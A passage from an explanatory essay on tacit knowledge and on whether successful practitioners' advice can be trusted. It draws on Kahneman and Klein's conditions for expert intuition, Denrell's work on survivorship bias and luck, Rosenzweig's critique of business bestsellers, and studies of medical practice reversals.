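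Justin Skycak, who develops mathematics courses, disagrees. He compares a subject to a tree, with basic skills in the trunk that a teacher can list and teach one at a time. Near the top, the skills combine in so many ways that nobody can list them all, and students have to learn from many varied problems. In *Critique of Article*, he argues that teachers often switch to this approach too early because listing skills is tedious. They may also set advanced problems before students have the basics, or fail to match the problems to what each student knows. Few adults would start a language by immersion without first learning some words and grammar. He adds that students pick up much tacit knowledge of a basic skill by using it in harder work, such as algebra in calculus.

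Neither side offers a trial that compares the two methods, and Skycak has a professional interest in explicit courses. They disagree more about when to start pursuing tacit knowledge directly than about whether it matters. In the chick-sexing experiment, a minute of explicit instruction greatly improved novices' accuracy. This supports Skycak on the timing and suggests that Commoncog gives up on explanation too soon. The physiotherapy experiment gives Nintil some support, because even first-year students gained more from experts' examples, but it did not compare those examples with an explicit course.

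A recording also can't correct the learner. *A Tacit Understanding*, by Wood, Rust and Horne, describes how designers worked with master craftsmen to put the craftsmen's skills into a web-based learning resource. The learners who tried it worked far from any craftsman but had online support, so the project tested more than recordings.

### How researchers choose their cases

A case like the laser can show that competent readers sometimes lack a detail they need, and it can identify the detail. It can't show how often this happens, since researchers choose such cases because the written instructions failed. Even if 98 of every 100 published procedures worked for their readers, the other two would provide plenty of material for case studies, and nobody would write about the laboratories where the instructions worked. Collins was open about having chosen the laser to illustrate an argument.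 He thought the field unusually suitable because it was new and its practitioners had not learned the necessary tricks during their training.

To estimate how often written instructions fail to pass on a skill, researchers would have to pick procedures before anyone knew which ones were hard to copy. They could then give every group the same instructions and randomly choose some groups to also visit a laboratory where the procedure already works.

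## Whether successful practitioners' general advice can be trusted

Advice on how to run a company, invest money or train a champion is much harder to check than instructions for building a laser, which physicists can test by seeing whether the laser works. A successful person may remember exactly what they did and explain it clearly, yet be wrong about which part of it made the difference.

### When intuition becomes skilled

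The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying intuitive judgements that go wrong, while Gary Klein, who interviewed the fire commanders, mostly studied ones that go right. They compared their views over several years and were surprised by how often they agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they give two conditions for developing skilled intuition.

The environment has to provide valid cues, which are features with a stable relationship to what happens next. A burning building probably shows signs before it collapses. But public information is unlikely to predict the price of a particular share, because traders would already have acted on it and changed the price. The person also needs enough practice to learn the cues, with quick and clear feedback. Firefighters can get this from house fires, but hardly from fires in damaged skyscrapers.

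Valid cues can still leave a lot of uncertainty about the outcome. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets win more often than bad ones, and players can learn to tell the two apart.

In some environments, practitioners get plenty of feedback but learn the wrong lesson from it. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and they later fell ill because he hadn't washed his hands and was infecting them. His record made him look like an excellent diagnostician, but a student who copied his method would have spread the disease further.

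A person can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. In 1992 James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people perform well, such as livestock judges and test pilots, and others in which they perform poorly, such as stockbrokers and personnel selectors. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

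### What Kahneman and Klein still disagreed about

Kahneman and Klein had different hunches about how often professionals' intuition fails, and they felt differently about replacing judgement with formulas. Both accepted that formulas do better than people when cues are weak, largely because, like the statistical models of judges, formulas apply the same weights every time. In a review of 136 studies by William Grove and colleagues, formulas were more accurate than human judges in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. When an organisation resisted a formula, Kahneman tended to see an obstacle to overcome, while Klein saw a reason to doubt the formula's value, since a formula needs the right variables, a measurable outcome and conditions that don't change much.

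Klein and Kahneman also had different experts in mind. Klein had studied engineers and weather forecasters, who often decline to answer questions outside their field and recommend someone else. Kahneman was thinking of financiers and psychotherapists, who get good feedback on their short-term judgements and then make long-term ones just as confidently. Experts like those Klein studied will sometimes admit to a learner that a question is beyond them, but the kind Kahneman had in mind probably won't.

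Both concluded that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as confident about the next candidate.

People's confidence in a judgement depends largely on how consistent their information is, not on how reliable it is. If three colleagues repeat the same rumour about a job applicant, their agreement makes the story more convincing without making it any more likely to be true. People also can't tell from how certain they feel whether a judgement comes from long experience or from a rough shortcut. So an adviser may be sincere and confident and still have nothing useful to offer.

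### From single cases to general rules

A person can meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions and still give bad general advice. These conditions concern judgements about particular cases, such as whether a floor is about to collapse, and don't cover the general rules a person draws from those cases.

Practitioners get much better feedback on their judgements about particular situations than on their general rules. A fire commander who expects a floor to collapse finds out within minutes whether that was right. The commander can't tell whether a training drill produces better crews without seeing similar crews that trained without it. But people who believe in a method tend to use it every time. A physiotherapist who gives every patient with a sore back the same exercises will see most of them recover, but many would have recovered without treatment.

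People who advise strangers get even less feedback. A reader who follows the advice in a founder's memoir and goes bankrupt is unlikely to tell the founder.

### Why most stars recommend boldness

Even if every successful person reports their method accurately, their combined advice can mislead. Suppose 1,000 founders run their companies boldly, borrowing heavily and staking everything on one product, while another 1,000 are cautious:

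| | Become stars | Do modestly | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold founders | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Cautious founders | 10 | 900 | 90 |

Of the 60 star founders, 50 were bold. If they all recommend what they did, five in six will recommend boldness. Yet 95 per cent of all the bold founders failed, compared with 9 per cent of the cautious ones.

The stars' advice to be bold is partly right, since boldness made stardom five times as likely. Whether others should follow it depends on what stardom is worth. If a modest success earns £1 million and a failure earns nothing, the two strategies earn the same on average when a star earns £22.5 million. If a star earns more than that, an investor who backs hundreds of companies should prefer bold founders. A founder with one company and a mortgage may still reasonably prefer the safer strategy, which offers a 91 per cent chance of staying in business.

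Now suppose stars do earn £22.5 million, so boldness makes no difference to average earnings. A researcher who studies only the companies that still exist will find that the bold ones earn £22.5 million each and the cautious ones about £1.24 million, which makes boldness look 18 times as profitable. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003), Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, shows that risky practices can seem to improve performance among surviving companies even if they are unrelated to performance among all the companies that ever tried them. Business books and the press make the problem worse by concentrating on the most successful survivors.

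Failures also go unseen inside companies, according to a 2004 Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Denrell's work. Firms promote managers who do well and remove those who do badly, so an ambitious junior sees only the senior managers whose risks paid off. Better statistics could correct for the missing failures if someone had recorded them, but Denrell thinks psychological biases would still mislead people.

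### Extreme success as a sign of luck

In *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (2012), Denrell and Chengwei Liu challenged the common assumption that, even though luck matters, the most successful person is the most likely to be highly skilled. In their model, people differ in skill and in how much each result depends on the one before. Success often builds on itself in this way. For example, a novelist whose first book sells well gets better publicity for the second.

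A small version of the model shows what can happen. Imagine 1,000 skilled people who each succeed 70 per cent of the time, whatever happened before. Another 1,000 are less skilled and work in a field where success builds on itself. Their first result is a coin toss. After that, they repeat their previous result nine times out of ten, and otherwise toss the coin again. After ten rounds, the expected numbers are:

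| | Skilled people | Less skilled people with lasting luck |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded 10 times out of 10 | 28 | 315 |
| Succeeded 7 times out of 10 | 267 | 41 |

Someone with a perfect record is therefore much less likely to be skilled than someone who succeeded seven times, so a learner should prefer the second person as a teacher.

This finding depends on the two groups facing different kinds of luck. If everyone's later results were independent of their earlier ones, a perfect record would be the best sign of skill. In chess or surgery, a very good record is hard to achieve by luck alone. The model applies best where early success brings money, attention or contacts that make the next success easier.

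### Books about excellent companies

Some of the most popular business advice comes from books that look for what successful companies have in common. For *In Search of Excellence* (1982), Tom Peters and Robert Waterman examined 43 excellent American companies and identified eight shared practices, such as staying close to the customer. But researchers who look only at successful companies can't tell whether the failures did the same things.

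Jim Collins and Jerry Porras recognised this problem. For *Built to Last* (1994), they matched 18 outstanding companies with 18 merely good ones in the same industries, and concluded that the outstanding ones had stronger cultures and bolder goals. Collins used a similar design in *Good to Great* (2001), which compared 11 companies that had risen from average to outstanding with 11 that hadn't.

Rosenzweig (2007), in *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance*, argues that these comparisons still fail because of the halo effect, the tendency to judge particular qualities from an overall impression. Much of the evidence came from press articles and from interviews with managers who already knew how the companies had performed. People call a company's culture strong and its leader visionary while it is making money, then call the same culture complacent and the same leader arrogant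 when profits fall. The researchers may therefore have learned how people describe successful companies rather than what made them successful.

An experiment by Barry Staw supports this explanation. Staw told some groups that they had done well on a task and others that they had done badly, although all had performed about equally. Members who believed their group had succeeded remembered it as more cohesive, with better communication and more openness to change. Their first-hand accounts of why they had succeeded were sincere, but partly reflected what Staw had told them.

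Collecting more of this evidence doesn't help, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample but the halo effect pushes every account in the same direction. Jim Collins's team read more than 6,000 articles, but if journalists generally praise winners, reading more articles doesn't reduce the bias. Some of the team's data, such as how often top managers left, were a matter of record and should be free of this bias.

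Rosenzweig also points out that of the 35 companies in *In Search of Excellence* with available data, 30 became less profitable over the following five years. Of 17 of the companies in *Built to Last*, only 8 beat the stock market average over five years, according to an interview with Rosenzweig in CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Any group of companies chosen for exceptional results will probably decline, because some of those results came from luck. Rosenzweig accepts this but considers the decline too large and too fast. However, he doesn't calculate how much decline to expect if the recommended practices worked, so it is hard to say how much would be too large. The comparison with the stock market also has a weakness. If investors already know that a company is well run, its share price will reflect that, and its shares may do no better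 than average even if it stays well run.

His point about competition is a stronger objection to the idea of a general recipe for success. Advice that gives one company an advantage may stop doing so once its rivals follow it too. In the 1990s the American retailer Kmart improved its purchasing and stock management, but Walmart and Target improved faster, and Kmart went bankrupt in 2002.

### Putting established medical practice to the test

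In medicine, researchers often test what practitioners already do. *A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established practice. In 146 of them (40.2 per cent), the practice was no better than doing less or using an older treatment, a result the paper calls a reversal. Another 138 articles (38.0 per cent) upheld the practice, and the remaining 79 were inconclusive. One reversed practice was treating advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which didn't help patients live longer.

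The share of all medical practices that are useless may be lower than 40 per cent, because researchers rarely spend money on testing a treatment that nobody doubts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 practices don't work, and researchers, following their suspicions, test 40 of those and only 60 of the 900 that do. They will reverse 40 per cent of the practices they test, although only 10 per cent of all practices are useless. A surgeon who reviewed the study for the website Science-Based Medicine suspected that the choice of journal raised the percentage further, because a famous journal is most likely to attract and publish surprising results.

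A later study covering a wider range of journals found a lower proportion. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, identified 396 reversals. Their counts imply that about a quarter of the 1,644 trials of established practices contradicted the practice, at least provisionally. Some of the remaining trials were inconclusive.

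Untested practices could be better or worse than the tested ones. Prasad and Ioannidis (2014), in *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices*, cite a finding that 48 per cent of the American College of Cardiology's recommendations rested on expert opinion alone. Some of these may be so obviously right that they need no trial, while others may be mistakes that nobody has questioned.

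Some reversed medical practices began with trials rather than with doctors generalising from their own patients. *Back to the future* (Bryson, 2014) describes how anaesthetists came to give beta-blockers, which slow the heart, to patients having surgery. Two small trials with 27 deaths between them suggested that the drugs prevented most deaths, and it was plausible that they did so by reducing the heart's need for oxygen. Doctors largely ignored three later trials that found no benefit. Opinion changed only after an international trial of more than 8,000 patients, published in 2008, in which 3.1 per cent of those who took a beta-blocker died within 30 days, compared with 2.3 per cent of the others.

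No anaesthetist could have noticed this difference at work. Among 500 similar patients who took the drug, about four more would die than the 11 or 12 expected without it, and no one could tell which deaths the drug had caused. An anaesthetist may be highly skilled at keeping a patient alive during an operation, where feedback comes within seconds, and still be unable to learn from experience whether a routine drug does slightly more harm than good.

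Even a good trial may not change what practitioners do. In 2007 a large trial found that for patients with stable chest pain, routinely opening narrowed heart arteries was no better than starting with drugs alone. Prasad and Ioannidis report that US use of the procedure fell by 13 per cent the following month but had returned to its earlier level by 2010. They accept that a treatment which fails on average may still help some patients, but think supporters of a discredited practice more often use this possibility as an excuse to continue.

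### What practitioners do know

The medical studies also partly support practitioners. Researchers upheld 138 established practices in a sample that probably overrepresented doubtful ones. Kahneman and Klein add that people are generally good at finding simple, valid cues if they have enough experience and quick feedback. Where those conditions hold, dismissing a practitioner's advice just because nobody has run a trial would be a mistake.

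Practitioners are most likely to be right about practical details. A restaurant owner knows how to keep fish fresh until the evening and how many tables one waiter can serve, because mistakes show up the same day. If the owner says that the restaurant thrives because diners can see into the kitchen, that is a guess based on one business with no comparison, so a newcomer has much less reason to trust it.

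Trials also leave many practical questions unanswered. A trial can show that a vaccine works, but a nurse learns how to inject a frightened child by doing it and by watching others. When people have to act before anyone has tested the alternatives, as they often do, a practitioner's opinion may be the best evidence available, especially if the advice takes little time or money to follow and is easy to abandon.

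### Choosing whom to believe

The investor Ray Dalio suggests in his book *Principles* (2017) giving most weight to people who have succeeded at the task at least three times and can explain their approach well when questioned.

Repeated success is good evidence of skill when luck is unlikely to repeat itself. If unskilled people have a one in ten chance of success each time, about one in 1,000 will succeed three times in a row. If the chance is one in two, 125 in 1,000 will. But in the less skilled group in the example above, whose results build on one another, about 451 in 1,000 will. A founder's second company may succeed because the first one brought money and contacts, so three successes may be little better evidence of skill than one.

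Requiring more successes doesn't always solve this problem. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows that as selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and then fall. This can happen when luck carries over from one period to the next and is occasionally enormous. Early rounds remove many of the less skilled, but the people who last longest are mostly those who once had extraordinary luck.

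Start-ups may be a field of this kind. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 per cent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. Luck, skill or both could produce such a lopsided distribution, so we can't tell which made a founder rich from the size of the fortune.

A practitioner's method may also work reliably, but for a different goal from the learner's. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, note that most earlier research studied young performers and adults below the very top. In those groups, people who practised their own discipline more tended to do better. But the paper also reports that world-class adults had practised their main discipline less in their early years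 than those just below them, and had spent more time on other activities. These are correlations among people who had already reached a high level, and selection can distort such comparisons. If the pattern is causal, though, a coach with a long list of junior champions could pass Dalio's filter and still give poor advice to a child who hopes to win as an adult.

Requiring a good explanation before trusting advice is less useful than it seems. Questioning can show whether an adviser knows the details and has thought about exceptions, but not whether the explanation is true. Staw's groups, for instance, would readily have explained successes they hadn't had. The requirement would also exclude people like the chick sexer Heimer Carlson, who was undoubtedly skilled. Learners' impressions are no safer a guide, since the readers of the word-game tips couldn't tell which advice had helped them.

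Better questions are whether the adviser quickly finds out if a decision was right, how many others used the same method, and what happened to them. Klein's premortem, designed for teams about to begin a project, could also help. The team imagines that the plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. A learner could ask an adviser to imagine that someone followed the advice carefully and failed, and to explain why. An adviser who can't think of a reason may never have considered who the advice doesn't suit. Kahneman and Klein recommend the method for plans, but they don't report a test of it on advisers.

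The results of an adviser's previous pupils are more informative than the adviser's own career, unless the adviser accepted only the most promising pupils. Sometimes learners can also test the advice themselves. For example, a salesperson could toss a coin before each call to decide whether to use a recommended opening line. If the old line wins a customer on 10% of calls and the new one would on 15%, the salesperson needs about 700 calls with each line for a good chance of detecting the difference. A call centre can make that many calls in a few days, but a founder can't start enough companies to test advice this way.
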